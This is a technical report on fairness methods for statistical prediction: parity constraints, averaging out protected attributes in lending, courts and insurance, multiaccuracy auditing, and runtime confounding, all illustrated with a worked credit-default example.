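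In the worked example, suppose the lender has money for 60 loans per 100 applicants. With no parity requirement, it lends to the 60 people with long credit histories and expects 8 defaults. If it must approve 60% of each group and uses separate cut-offs, it lends to 30 of the 40 people with long histories in group Z = 0. In group Z = 1, it lends to all 20 people with long histories and 10 of the 30 with short ones. It then expects 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 defaults.

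A blind lender can only choose what share of applicants with long credit histories to approve (a_L) and what share of those with short ones (a_S). Its approval rates are 0.8a_L + 0.2a_S in group Z = 0 and 0.4a_L + 0.6a_S in group Z = 1, which are equal only if a_L = a_S. The lender therefore has to ignore credit history, the one thing it knows, and allocate loans by lottery. It should then expect 13.8 defaults. Of the 5.8 additional defaults, 3 are due to parity and 2.8 to blindness. A real lender has many more features and would rarely have to use a lottery, but parity and blindness would each still add defaults.

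Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the first of these drawbacks for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the favourable decision was release before trial. They compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. A single risk cut-off would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Using a separate cut-off for each race to equalise these rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained would have been released under the single cut-off. The risk model left out race, and adding it didn't improve the predictions, so race mattered only for the choice of cut-off.

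### When the features give the group away

If V reveals Z completely, a blind rule can apply the separate cut-offs exactly and make the same decisions as a rule that uses Z. Lipton and colleagues call this indirect treatment disparity. It is hard to see how deleting Z then helps a person who is refused a loan. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper doubted that this would happen much in practice, since a competent analyst would first check for features that reveal Z.

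V usually reveals Z only in part, so the blind classifier can raise a group's selection rate only by rewarding features that are common in that group. This favours members of the other group who have those features and penalises members of the disadvantaged group who lack them, even if they are among the best qualified.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11, so employers had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which was longer on average for women and had played no part in hiring. Zafar's classifier, trained on these data, brought men's and women's hiring rates close to equality by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women who had enough experience to be hired under the old practice, and accepted some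 long-haired men who had too little.

At c = 0, Zafar's formula requires the groups to have the same average score. Women have 6 years less experience on average, so if the classifier gives experience any weight, it has to offset the difference by also giving weight to hair length. If women's hair were 10 centimetres longer than men's on average, each centimetre would have to count the same as 0.6 years of experience. A woman with hair 10 centimetres shorter than another woman's would then need 6 more years of experience to get the same score.

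Separate cut-offs can't cause this reordering, because within each group the candidate with the better prospects always ranks higher. If an employer lowers the cut-off for women, no woman who would have been hired before loses her place.

The simulation included a feature solely to make the problem easy to see. Lipton and colleagues also looked for the problem in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a US university. Reviewers had approved men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's approvals to rejections. The other features, such as country and field of interest, predicted gender only a little better than chance. The researchers then trained one ordinary model on the altered data and another with Zafar's constraint. The constrained model rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model would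 have admitted, including 5 women. The method was meant to compensate women for past bias, but it made these few women worse off, presumably because they looked more like the male applicants on paper.

The researchers then ran the comparison on five public datasets, and separate cut-offs again did better. The difference was large on the Income dataset, a version of the census data that Zafar and colleagues had used. At equal accuracy, the blind method selected women at 29% of the rate for men, while separate cut-offs selected them at 52.9% of the rate for men.

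### How much the case against blind training proves

The proof shows that blindness can reduce accuracy, but the experiments don't measure the smallest possible loss. Lipton and colleagues tested only one blind method, Zafar's, which constrains average scores as a stand-in for selection rates. Some of the gap between 29% and 52.9% may come from that stand-in and from the limits of a linear model. Researchers have since worked out the most accurate blind rule under parity, which would be a fairer comparison. A NeurIPS reviewer made a related point about the paper's title, that the failures of existing methods don't rule out a better one.

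Another reviewer pointed out that the theory assumes the decision-maker knows the true risks, when in practice it has to estimate them. A lender with few past borrowers from a group may estimate that group's risks badly, which would make its separate cut-offs less accurate than the theorem implies. Confounded past decisions can also distort the estimates.

The most serious difficulty is that the better-performing rule uses the attribute that the law withholds, so it is disparate treatment. If a court would allow blind training but forbid separate cut-offs, the blind method may be the best lawful option, as one of the reviewers observed, and its inferiority to an illegal rule is irrelevant. Lipton and colleagues reply that open treatment disparity is preferable to hidden disparity. This is a fairly strong argument about what the law should allow, because the short-haired woman in the simulation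 could reasonably say that the blind classifier had judged her by her resemblance to men. But it is of little use to a lender that has to comply with current law.

Lipton and the philosopher Sina Fazelpour later criticised the aim of equal selection rates itself. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), they object that parity methods measure how far the present world departs from an imagined just one and shrink the difference, without regard to what caused it or who is responsible for putting it right. The criticism applies to separate cut-offs as much as to blind classifiers. In the worked example, parity means lending to ten people in group Z = 1 with short credit histories, four of whom will probably default. If their risk is high because employers discriminated against them, a loan they can't repay is a poor remedy.

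The theorem is limited to this aim. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved a similar result for equal false positive rates, which in their setting means detaining the same share of harmless defendants in each group. Neither result applies to a lender that accepts unequal approval rates and only wants each feature to be weighted by its own relationship to repayment. Such a lender would use Z in training only to remove the proxy effect.

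## From 2011: estimating with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor proposed a method for such a lender in 2011. It uses Z to estimate how much weight each feature should get in its own right, then gives each applicant a prediction that doesn't depend on their group. It does not try to equalise approval rates.

The analyst first fits a model that predicts the outcome from V and Z together. Write μ(v, z) for its prediction for a person in group z with features v. When a new applicant arrives, the lender runs the model once for each possible group, without knowing which one is correct, and averages the results using the groups' shares of the whole population:

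h(v) = Σ_z P(Z = z) × μ(v, z).

The best blind prediction, E[Y | V = v], averages the same group-specific predictions but weights each group by its share of the people with features v. The averaging formula uses the same weights for everyone, so a feature that is common in one group can no longer move the prediction towards that group's risk.

In the worked example, each group makes up half of the applicants, so the formula gives (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15 for a long credit history and (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35 for a short one. The gap is 0.20, the same difference that credit history makes within each group.

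To see why this works, suppose that risk is the sum of a part that depends on the features and a part that depends on the group, so that μ(v, z) = f(v) + g(z). Then

h(v) = f(v) + E[g(Z)],

E[Y | V = v] = f(v) + E[g(Z) | V = v].

The last term of the first line is the same for every applicant, so any difference between two applicants comes from f. The last term of the second line changes with v, and that change is the proxy effect. In the example, belonging to group Z = 1 adds 0.10 to a person's risk, and the group makes up three quarters of applicants with short histories and one third of those with long ones. If the lender simply deletes Z, the excess weight on credit history is therefore (3/4 − 1/3) × 0.10 = 0.042.

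In an ordinary linear regression, entering the population average of Z for everyone gives the same result as averaging the predictions over Z. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) describes the method using this shortcut. In a logistic regression the shortcut gives a different answer, because effects add up in log-odds rather than probabilities. Suppose such a model predicts 0.10 for a person if they belong to one group and 0.40 if they belong to the other. If the groups are equally large, the average prediction is 0.25, but entering Z = 0.5 gives 0.21.

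In the worked example, averaging raises the mean squared error by only about 0.0004 over the best blind prediction, to 0.1635. Pope and Sydnor compare their method with the blunter policy of banning contentious features outright. A lender that banned credit history would have to give every applicant the same prediction, with an error of 0.1771. Averaging keeps 97% of the accuracy that credit history adds.

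### The unemployment data

Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services. Under this US programme, states predict which newly unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits and refer them to services meant to get them back to work sooner. According to van Landeghem and colleagues, the method reduced the share of Black jobseekers in the high-risk group from 22% to 16%, with some loss of predictive power.

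Whether this helped Black jobseekers depends on what happens to people in the high-risk group. If the state makes them attend demanding training sessions, a model that puts more weight on features correlated with race places an extra burden on Black jobseekers because employers discriminate against them. If the state offers voluntary help, the corrected model offers it to fewer Black jobseekers, some of whom need it because of that discrimination. Van Landeghem and colleagues draw the same distinction between compulsory programmes and additional opportunities. The formula removes the proxy effect in both cases, but an analyst can't use it to determine whether doing so is desirable.

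### When a feature means different things in different groups

So far, a long credit history lowered risk by the same amount in both groups. Suppose instead that it lowers risk by 0.20 in group Z = 0 but only by 0.10 in group Z = 1, where the risk is now 0.30 with a long history and 0.40 with a short one. Statisticians call this an interaction between V and Z. The formula gives 0.20 for a long history and 0.35 for a short one. The difference of 0.15 falls between the two groups' effects and is correct for neither group.

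The predictions are also too high on average, at 0.26 across all applicants compared with an actual risk of 0.25. In the original example, the formula overstated the risk for people with long histories and understated it for people with short ones, and the two errors cancelled out, but with an interaction they generally don't. Tenev points out that this matters for machine learning because methods such as XGBoost routinely include interactions.

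Tenev has a more serious worry about small minorities. If a group makes up only a few per cent of the population, it hardly affects h, and the formula more or less returns the majority's risk. Imagine that 5% of applicants belong to a community whose members often borrow from relatives and don't own a credit card. Applicants without a card have a risk of 0.40 in the majority but only 0.10 in this community. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.385, and a lender that accepts risks of up to one in three refuses them all. If three quarters of the applicants without a card come from the community, the best blind prediction is 0.175 and the lender would approve them, so in this case removing the proxy effect harms the minority.

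Averaging doesn't help in Morgenstern and Roth's example either, where a feature's meaning is reversed for a minority that makes up one third of the population. The formula gives predictions of 2/3 and 1/3, so a classifier with a cut-off of one half is still wrong about everyone in the minority.

### Yang and Dobbie's two algorithms for the courts

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applied the idea to the risk scores judges consult when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. All the commonly used scores leave out race, and many also leave out features such as employment and education because they correlate with it. Yang and Dobbie argue that nobody could apply this approach consistently. Nearly every input correlates with race, so a score that excluded all such inputs would have almost none left.

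They propose two alternatives. Their "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm estimates the model with race and then gives every defendant the average value for it, as Pope and Sydnor do. Their "minorities-as-whites" algorithm estimates how the features relate to the outcome among white defendants and applies that relationship to everyone, which is equivalent to using the averaging formula with all the weight on white defendants.

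If the lender in the worked example treated everyone as a member of group Z = 0, it would predict 0.10 for a long history and 0.30 for a short one. The gap is again 0.20, but every prediction is 0.05 lower than under averaging, and the average risk of group Z = 1 is understated by 0.10. This makes no difference to a lender that can fund only a fixed number of loans, because both algorithms rank the applicants identically. With the interaction described above, averaging gives a gap of 0.15 between long and short histories, while treating everyone as a member of group Z = 0 keeps that group's gap of 0.20.

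Taking white defendants as the standard is easiest to justify if the records of Black defendants are less reliable, for instance because the police arrest them more readily for the same conduct. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that biased policing can lengthen a person's criminal record, but neither algorithm corrects the features. A defendant with two extra arrests for that reason still receives a higher score under both algorithms.

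Yang and Dobbie argue that the usual scores do use race, through the extra weight they put on its correlates, and that this violates the principles behind the Equal Protection Clause. Their argument challenges the usual view that such scores are safe because they do not use race. Their own algorithms give the same score to any two people with the same features, and no feature gains weight by standing in for race. This is a strong argument about how the finished score treats defendants, but a court would still have to accept the use of race in the estimation step, and lawyers disagree on that point.

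They tested both algorithms on New York City court records of arraignments from 2008 to 2013, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*. Nearly all commonly used types of score had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants. Both proposed algorithms substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

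The worked example couldn't produce such a result with a fixed number of loans, because it has only one feature, and changing that feature's weight doesn't change the ranking. A real score has many features, and averaging takes the most weight away from those most closely tied to race, so defendants with those features move down the ranking and others move up.

### Insurance prices

The European Commission's guidelines for insurers did not settle how much of the weight given to a car's engine size reflects the driver's sex. The averaging formula is one way to estimate that share.

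Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich introduced it to insurance mathematics in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022). *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits that paper with the field's first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. The 2022 paper distinguishes three prices. The "best-estimate price" is the expected cost of claims given V and Z, and the "unawareness price" is the expected cost given V alone. The "discrimination-free price" averages the best-estimate prices over a fixed distribution of Z. The distribution is usually the groups' shares of the insurer's customers, but an insurer may choose another, for example to make total premiums match total claims. In the example with the interaction, a weight of about 0.44 on group Z = 1 instead of 0.50 would bring the average prediction back to 0.25.

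*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, by the same researchers, works through an artificial health insurance portfolio of 100,000 customers. The insurer may price by age and smoking but not by gender. Women make up 45% of the customers and 80% of the smokers. Smoking raises claims slightly, and women between 20 and 40 have an extra type of claim that men of that age almost never have.

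In the simulation's formulas, smoking at age 30 raises the expected number of claims by about 3% among women and 5% among men. The unawareness price is nevertheless 36% higher for smokers, because most smokers are women and most non-smokers are men, so smoking acts as a proxy for sex. The discrimination-free price is 4% higher for smokers. Under the unawareness price, a young man who smokes would pay a good part of the cost of claims that he can't make.

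The researchers measured accuracy over the whole portfolio with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how far the predicted distribution of claims is from the true one. The discrimination-free price was about 25% further from the best estimate than the unawareness price was. This relative loss is larger than in the lending example, as one would expect when a feature reveals so much about the group.

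They also note that the proxy effect depends on who an insurer's customers are. Two companies may have identical claim costs for every type of person, but if women make up 80% of one company's smokers and 45% of the other's, their unawareness prices for the same smoker will differ. Their discrimination-free prices will be the same if both companies use the same distribution of Z.

### When the insurer knows the attribute for only some customers

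The formula requires μ(v, z), which an insurer can't estimate directly for customers whose gender or ethnicity it never recorded. It could train on only the complete records, but that may mean discarding most of the data. The multi-task network can use the incomplete records as well.

It consists of two neural networks that are trained together and take only V as input. One produces a price for each group, and the other estimates the probability that a customer belongs to each group. The average of the group prices, weighted by these probabilities, is an unawareness price. If a customer's gender is on record, training compares the price for that gender with the customer's actual claims, and the estimated probabilities with the actual gender. Training also compares the unawareness price with the claims for all customers, so records without gender can still improve the estimates. After training,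 the insurer drops the estimated probabilities and averages the group prices with fixed weights. The final price therefore doesn't use the inferred gender, although the method has to infer gender from other features during training.

When every customer's gender was recorded, an ordinary network that took gender as an input did slightly better than the multi-task network. Once gender was missing for more than about half of the customers, the multi-task network produced more accurate discrimination-free prices. With 70% missing at random, its error was 0.30 (in thousandths of the divergence measure), compared with 0.55 for an ordinary network trained only on the records that included gender.

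The advantage grew when gender was not missing at random. The researchers removed gender for 90% of smokers aged 45 or under, most of whom were women, and for 70% of everyone else, which left women as only 40.3% of the complete records. The multi-task network estimated their true share almost exactly, at 44.9%, and its error was 0.38 compared with 0.93. The customers were simulated and had two features, so the margins would probably differ for a real insurer. The researchers also caution that the network can't make up for a group being rare in the portfolio itself, such as elderly women who smoke.

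### Attributes masked by privacy noise

Zhang and colleagues address the case where nobody holds reliable records of the attribute. Customers may be more willing to reveal it if a random device sometimes changes their answer, so that no single answer proves which group a customer belongs to. In their method, a trusted third party holds these masked answers. The insurer sends the third party its customers' claims and transformed features, and the third party estimates the group prices and returns them.

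The third party can correct for the noise in aggregate if it knows how often answers are true. With two groups and answers that are true 90% of the time, it counts each record 1.125 times towards the group reported and −0.125 times towards the other. Over many customers, the effects of the false answers cancel out. If answers are true only 70% of the time, the weights become 1.75 and −0.75, and the estimates are much less stable. At 50%, no weights will work because the answers contain no information about which group a customer belongs to.

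The experiments followed this pattern. In a simulation with 5,000 customers, accuracy fell only a little when the share of true answers dropped from 90% to 80%, but considerably more when it fell to 70%. In data on health costs for 1,338 Americans, where sex was the attribute and the researchers added the noise, more noise again generally meant larger errors.

If the third party doesn't know the noise level, it can estimate the share of true answers by checking the answers of customers whose features reveal their group for certain. This works only if such customers exist. In the health data, the estimates were too low at every noise level, and the tests showed that underestimating the share does more damage than overestimating it.

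### What averaging leaves unequal

Removing the proxy effect does not make decisions equal. The lender in the worked example still approves 80% of group Z = 0 and 40% of group Z = 1, because long credit histories are less common in group Z = 1. The insurance researchers say explicitly that their definition of indirect discrimination is narrow and does not cover disparate impact.

Averaging can widen the gap between groups. Suppose members of group Z = 1 had a risk 0.10 lower than others with the same credit history, rather than 0.10 higher. The best blind predictor would then put too little weight on credit history, and its predictions for short and long histories would differ by 0.158 instead of 0.20. Averaging would correct this by raising predictions for people with short histories, most of whom are in group Z = 1, so a lender can't assume that a proxy effect always works against the disadvantaged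 group.

The formula also relies on predictions for combinations of V and Z that may be rare, so the correction is least reliable for features that strongly reveal the group, which are the ones that most need it. Of the white and Black home-loan applicants in the New York data for 2022, 92% were white. In a neighbourhood where only 2% of these applicants were white, the best blind predictor would give their risk a weight of 2%, but the averaging formula would give it 92%. If the lender had seen three white applicants there, the prediction for everyone in the neighbourhood would depend mainly on those three, or on what the model had learned from white applicants elsewhere. If the lender had seen none, it couldn't tell from the data whether the prediction was right.

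Finally, the predictions can be wrong on average for each group. In the worked example, averaging understates the mean risk of group Z = 1 by 0.05, while the best blind predictor understates it by 0.042. Both overstate the mean risk of group Z = 0 by the same amounts. Averaging has the larger error because it removes the proxy effect, which had moved each group's average prediction closer to its actual risk.

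## From 2018: multiaccuracy, or zero average error on many groups

In the worked example, deleting Z and averaging it out understate the average risk of group Z = 1 by 0.042 and 0.05, respectively. Multiaccuracy, a fairness standard proposed in 2018, addresses errors of this kind by requiring a model's average error to be close to zero on every group in a stated collection. The groups may overlap. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea along with a stronger requirement, multicalibration. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) then gave a practical method for repairing an existing classifier. Researchers later applied multiaccuracy to estimates of treatment effects and to proxies for the protected attribute.

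### The two definitions

Let c be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A predictor h is multiaccurate with tolerance α if

|E[c × (Y − h)]| ≤ α for every group in the collection.

Multiplying the residual, Y − h, by c sets it to zero for people outside the group, but the average still runs over the whole population. The measured error for a group that makes up 5% of the population therefore can't exceed 0.05, even if the model is completely wrong about every member. To protect a small group, an analyst has to set α well below that group's share of the population. The first version of *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hebert-Johnson and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by averaging within each group. The best blind predictor's error on group Z = 1 is 0.021 when averaged over the whole population and 0.042 when averaged within the group.

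Multicalibration applies the same test at each predicted value v and then averages the results:

E_v |E[c × (Y − h) | h = v]| ≤ α.

Among the members of a group who receive a prediction of 0.20, about 20% should default, and the same should hold for every other predicted value. Multiaccuracy is weaker because predictions that are too high for some members of a group can cancel out predictions that are too low for others.

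The collection of groups can be very large. Kim and colleagues give the example of every group defined by combining four characteristics, such as race and gender. The collection can't include every conceivable group, because a model with no average error on any of them would have to predict each person's outcome exactly. The guarantee covers only groups that a fairly simple learning algorithm can find.

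### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, takes a finished classifier and a modest sample of new cases with known outcomes. It requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. It first splits people by whether the classifier gives them a probability above one half, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes.

A simple learner called the auditor, such as a small decision tree, then tries to predict the errors h − Y from the available features. It gives each person a score s between −1 and 1, which is positive where the predictions seem too high and negative where they seem too low. The auditor does this for the whole sample and for each of the two parts, and the algorithm keeps the set of scores that best matches the errors. If the average of s × (h − Y) for that set is at most α, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it multiplies the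 odds of each prediction by e^(−ηs), where η is a step size, and runs the audit again, ideally on fresh data.

For instance, with η = 1 and a score of 0.5, a prediction of 0.60 falls to 0.48. If a person's score is zero, their prediction doesn't change.

The algorithm has to stop because every correction reduces a quantity that can't go below zero. That quantity is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to what actually happened). Kim and colleagues show that one correction lowers it by at least

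η × E[s(h − Y)] − η².

After allowing for sampling error, the algorithm makes a correction only if E[s(h − Y)] is at least α/2. With η = α/4, the loss therefore falls by at least α²/16 with each correction, and the number of corrections can't exceed 16/α² times the starting loss. A model that gives everyone a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693, so with α = 0.1 the limit is 1,109 corrections. The experiments used faster variants and needed between 5 and 50 corrections.

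Kim and colleagues also prove a "do no harm" guarantee. If the original classifier misclassifies a share e of an audited group, the corrected one misclassifies at most 3e + 4β of it, where β is at least α divided by the group's share of the population. This bound is loose, since it would allow an error rate of 5% to triple, but they call it very pessimistic and did not expect any increase in practice.

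### Results for groups the auditor couldn't see

Their first test was modelled on Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender-recognition systems were much less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 200,000 photographs of faces to tell men from women. They audited it on 855 faces from Buolamwini and Gebru's balanced collection and tested it on another 415.

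The original network misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women (about 35 of 88) and none of the light-skinned men. After five rounds, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to 12.5% (about 11 of 88). The error rate for dark-skinned men rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, or from one man to three.

On a larger and less balanced set of 6,880 faces, the error for Black women fell from 20.4% to 8.2%, but the error for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues report that the overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. However, the overall error calculated from their separate figures for women and men is 4.9%, so the overall improvement was probably smaller than reported.

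The auditor had labels for gender, which was the outcome, but not for race or skin colour. It worked from a compressed version of each photograph that preserved details such as skin colour, and by the second round the faces with the strongest scores all belonged to dark-skinned women. When Kim and colleagues instead gave it features from inside the original network, which probably carried less of this information, the error for dark-skinned women fell only to 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. The auditor could find the group because the features revealed skin colour, and a loan application usually reveals much less about race than a photograph does.

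Two other tests used tabular data. In one, Kim and colleagues took the census data that Zafar and colleagues had used, removed race and gender, trained a neural network to predict high incomes, and corrected it using 3,017 further records. The overall error fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. It fell from 24.9% to 18.3% for white men, but only from 4.8% to 4.5% for Black women, for whom the network was already most accurate. Separate networks for each combination of race and gender, trained on the same records, did no better overall than the original network. Only about 145 of those records would have belonged to Black women, which is very few for training a network.

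The other test used real health records from 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, but the disease was invented and followed a different formula in each of four groups defined by age and sex. Neither the model nor the auditor received age or sex. The error for older women, the smallest group, fell from 36.8% to 26.5%, and every other group's error fell too.

These are good results, but they don't show that an auditor without Z can replace one that has it. Kim and colleagues accept that some of the gain may come from original models they could have trained better. An ordinary model may also come close to the standard without correction. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) fitted a logistic regression to nearly the same census data without the group attribute. They sorted people into ten bands by score, and in every band the confidence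 intervals for the groups' actual outcomes overlapped.

### What withholding the attribute costs

A model that uses only V may still have a nonzero average error on groups defined by Z, however good the auditor is. The derivation below and the example after it are this report's own.

The best blind prediction is ν(V) = E[Y | V]. Its average error is zero on any group defined by the features V, such as everyone with a short credit history. This is because people with the same features are either all in the group or all outside it, and their residuals average zero.

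Now let G be 1 for members of group Z = 1 and 0 for everyone else. People with the same features may differ in G. Among those with features v, the average of G × (Y − ν) is

E[GY | V = v] − E[G | V = v] × E[Y | V = v],

which is the definition of the covariance between G and Y at that v. Averaging over the population gives

E[G × (Y − ν(V))] = E[Cov(G, Y | V)].

With two groups, the covariance at v equals π(v) × (1 − π(v)) × (μ(v, 1) − μ(v, 0)), where π(v) is the probability that a person with features v belongs to group Z = 1 and μ(v, z) is the risk for a person with features v in group z. The covariance is zero if v determines the group or if both groups have the same risk at v.

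In the worked example, it is 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.0222 for applicants with long credit histories and 3/4 × 1/4 × 0.10 = 0.0188 for those with short ones. Since 60% of applicants have long histories, the overall average is 0.0208. Dividing this by 1/2, the share of applicants in group Z = 1, gives 0.042, the amount by which the best blind predictor understates that group's risk.

An auditor that sees only V can't detect this error. If it weighted applicants by their estimated probability of belonging to group Z = 1, it would estimate the group's default rate at 0.278, which equals the model's average prediction for the group. The model would therefore pass, although the true rate is 0.32. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found the same problem in estimates of racial gaps in mortgage approval that infer race from where applicants live. With probability weighting, the only source of bias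 was the difference in approval rates between races within the same area, and in the mortgage data this bias made the overall gap look too small.

Even if nobody has Z and Y for the same people, we can still put an upper bound on the error. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove that the error on a true group is at most the error on a guessed version of the group plus the smaller of e and √(e × the model's mean squared error), where e is the share of people the guess misclassifies. If the lender in the example guessed Z = 1 for everyone with a short history, e would be 0.30 and the bound would be 0.22, about ten times the actual error of 0.021.

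The limit is tighter when the guesses are good. For predictions of income from California census records, correcting the model on the guessed groups lowered the guaranteed maximum multicalibration error from 0.21 to 0.13. For chest X-rays, it fell from 0.42 to 0.13. But each group's error is averaged over the whole population, so a limit of 0.13 guarantees nothing for a group that makes up less than 13% of the population.

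Liu and colleagues show that withholding Z increases the mean squared error by exactly the average variance of μ(V, Z) among people with the same features. In the worked example, the error rises by 0.0021, from 0.1610 to 0.1631. They also prove that a model's calibration error by group, averaged over everyone, is at most four times the square root of this increase. In the example, that bound is 0.18 and the actual calibration error is 0.042. Because of the square root, a loss of overall accuracy that looks negligible can come with a sizeable error for a group.

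### Forcing the error to zero

If the lender could use Z when making decisions, it could correct its predictions by adding 0.042 to each one for group Z = 1 and subtracting 0.042 from each one for group Z = 0. Bharti and colleagues describe a general version of this correction, which fits one adjustment for each group and never increases the mean squared error. In the example, it would lower the error from 0.1631 to 0.1613.

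A blind lender can also bring both groups' average errors to zero, but at the expense of accuracy. Let a be its prediction for a long history and b its prediction for a short one. The average predictions have to match the groups' actual risks:

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.14 in group Z = 0,

0.4a + 0.6b = 0.32 in group Z = 1.

The only solution is a = 0.05 and b = 0.50.

| Credit history | Group | Actual risk | Best blind prediction | Prediction with zero average error on both groups |
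|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Z = 0 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| Short | Z = 0 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Long | Z = 1 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| Short | Z = 1 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

All four kinds of applicant now get a prediction further from their actual risk than before. The mean squared error rises by about 0.010, to 0.1735, which cancels roughly three quarters of the accuracy that credit history had added. The gap between the two predictions is 0.45, and only 0.20 of that reflects credit history itself. The other 0.25 is the proxy effect, up from 0.042. It grew because a blind model can raise its average prediction for group Z = 1 only by raising predictions for people who resemble its members. A lender that did this on purpose might also violate Regulation B's limit on intentional proxies.

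With more features there are many ways to reach zero average error on both groups. The one that adds least to the mean squared error is

h(v) = ν(v) + λ × (π(v) − P(Z = 1)), with λ = E[Cov(G, Y | V)] / Var(π(V)),

and it adds E[Cov(G, Y | V)]² / Var(π(V)). In the example λ is 0.0208/0.0417 = 0.5. The model therefore acts as if belonging to group Z = 1 raised a person's risk by 0.50, on top of the proxy effect already in ν, when the true figure is 0.10.

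For a given covariance, the penalty grows as the features reveal less about the group, because Var(π(V)) shrinks. If long histories were equally common in both groups, every blind predictor would give both groups the same average prediction, so none could match two different default rates. The formula can also produce predictions below 0 or above 1. A lender whose features barely distinguish the groups is probably better off accepting the error than trying to force it to zero.

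No blind predictor can be multicalibrated on both groups in this example. If it gives different predictions for long and short histories, all applicants with long histories get the same number, although their risk is 0.10 in one group and 0.20 in the other. If it gives everyone the same prediction, that number would have to equal both groups' average risks, 0.14 and 0.32.

### What multiaccuracy leaves unprotected

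A correct group average guarantees little about individual predictions. Under the forced predictor, applicants from group Z = 0 with short histories have a risk of 0.30 but receive a prediction of 0.50. The group's average is correct only because the predictions for the other 80% of its members are too low. Multicalibration has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues point out that a model could give every person the average risk of their group and still be perfectly calibrated by group. In the example, a model with access to Z could do this by predicting 0.14 for everyone in one group and 0.32 for everyone in the other, ignoring credit history.

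Adding more groups to the collection helps, since a model that ignores credit history would fail on a group such as "members of Z = 1 with long histories". But multiaccuracy is a fairly weak requirement even on a large collection. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* by constructing a perfectly multiaccurate predictor whose output is useless for guessing the outcome, even though the collection contains a rule that is right 75% of the time. If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, rounding its predictions does at least as well as the best rule in the collection. Adding calibration takes little computing time, so they recommend the combination as a faster alternative to multicalibration. The forced predictor in the example is not calibrated, because 13.3% of the applicants to whom it gives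 a risk of 0.05 would default.

Multiaccuracy also doesn't equalise error rates or satisfy demographic parity, and enforcing it can widen both gaps. Among applicants who would repay, the best blind predictor gives an average risk of 0.26 in group Z = 1 and 0.17 in group Z = 0. The forced predictor gives 0.29 and 0.12, which nearly doubles the difference. The gap between the groups' overall average predictions grows from 0.097 to 0.18, because that is the real difference in their default rates. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when groups have different rates of the outcome, scores close to the best possible ones must differ between groups on average. Unless the outcome is perfectly predictable, the average scores must also differ between groups among people with the same outcome.

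Multiaccuracy treats an underestimate of a group's risk the same way in every application, but whether the group benefits from correcting it depends on what the prediction is for. A lender that understates a group's risk of default may offer its members cheaper loans, and correcting the error would raise their interest rates. A child welfare agency that understates the risk to children in a group may fail to investigate cases where they need help.

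Finally, multiaccuracy is judged against recorded outcomes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a model with zero average error on arrests will overstate that group's offending. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, show that multiaccuracy can keep bad data about one group from distorting predictions for others. They study algorithms that limit the change in a group's average prediction according to how much that group's own data has been corrupted, and prove that any useful algorithm of this kind must be multiaccurate. Such an algorithm keeps the other groups' average predictions roughly what they would have been with clean data, but it does not help the group with the bad records. A lender's records also cover only the loans it granted, so a model can have zero average error on every group of past borrowers and still be wrong on average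 about the same groups of applicants.

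## 2020: runtime confounding and doubly robust prediction

In 2020 Coston and colleagues proposed two ways to correct for runtime confounding, which occurs when the withheld attribute has influenced both past decisions and outcomes. Both use the attribute in training and produce a predictor that works without it. They aim to predict accurately from the available features, so neither tries to equalise approval rates or remove the proxy effect.

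The methods also apply to factors other than protected attributes. In child welfare, for instance, the finished model can't use what the caller told the hotline, because the agency's software can't process speech during the call.

### Potential outcomes and selective labels

A potential outcome, written Y^a, is the outcome a person would have if an official made decision a. Each report of child abuse has two, one if the agency investigates and one if it doesn't. The agency sees only the outcome of the decision it made.

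Many risk models do not make this distinction. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) object in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that such models estimate the risk under officials' past decisions, while a call worker needs to know the risk under a decision not yet made. Suppose a type of case has a 50% chance of leading to another report if the agency does nothing and a 10% chance if it investigates, and the agency has investigated nearly all of them. The records then show repeat reports in little more than 10% of these cases. A model trained on those records would rate such cases as low-risk, and call workers who trusted it would stop investigating the families that investigation helps most.

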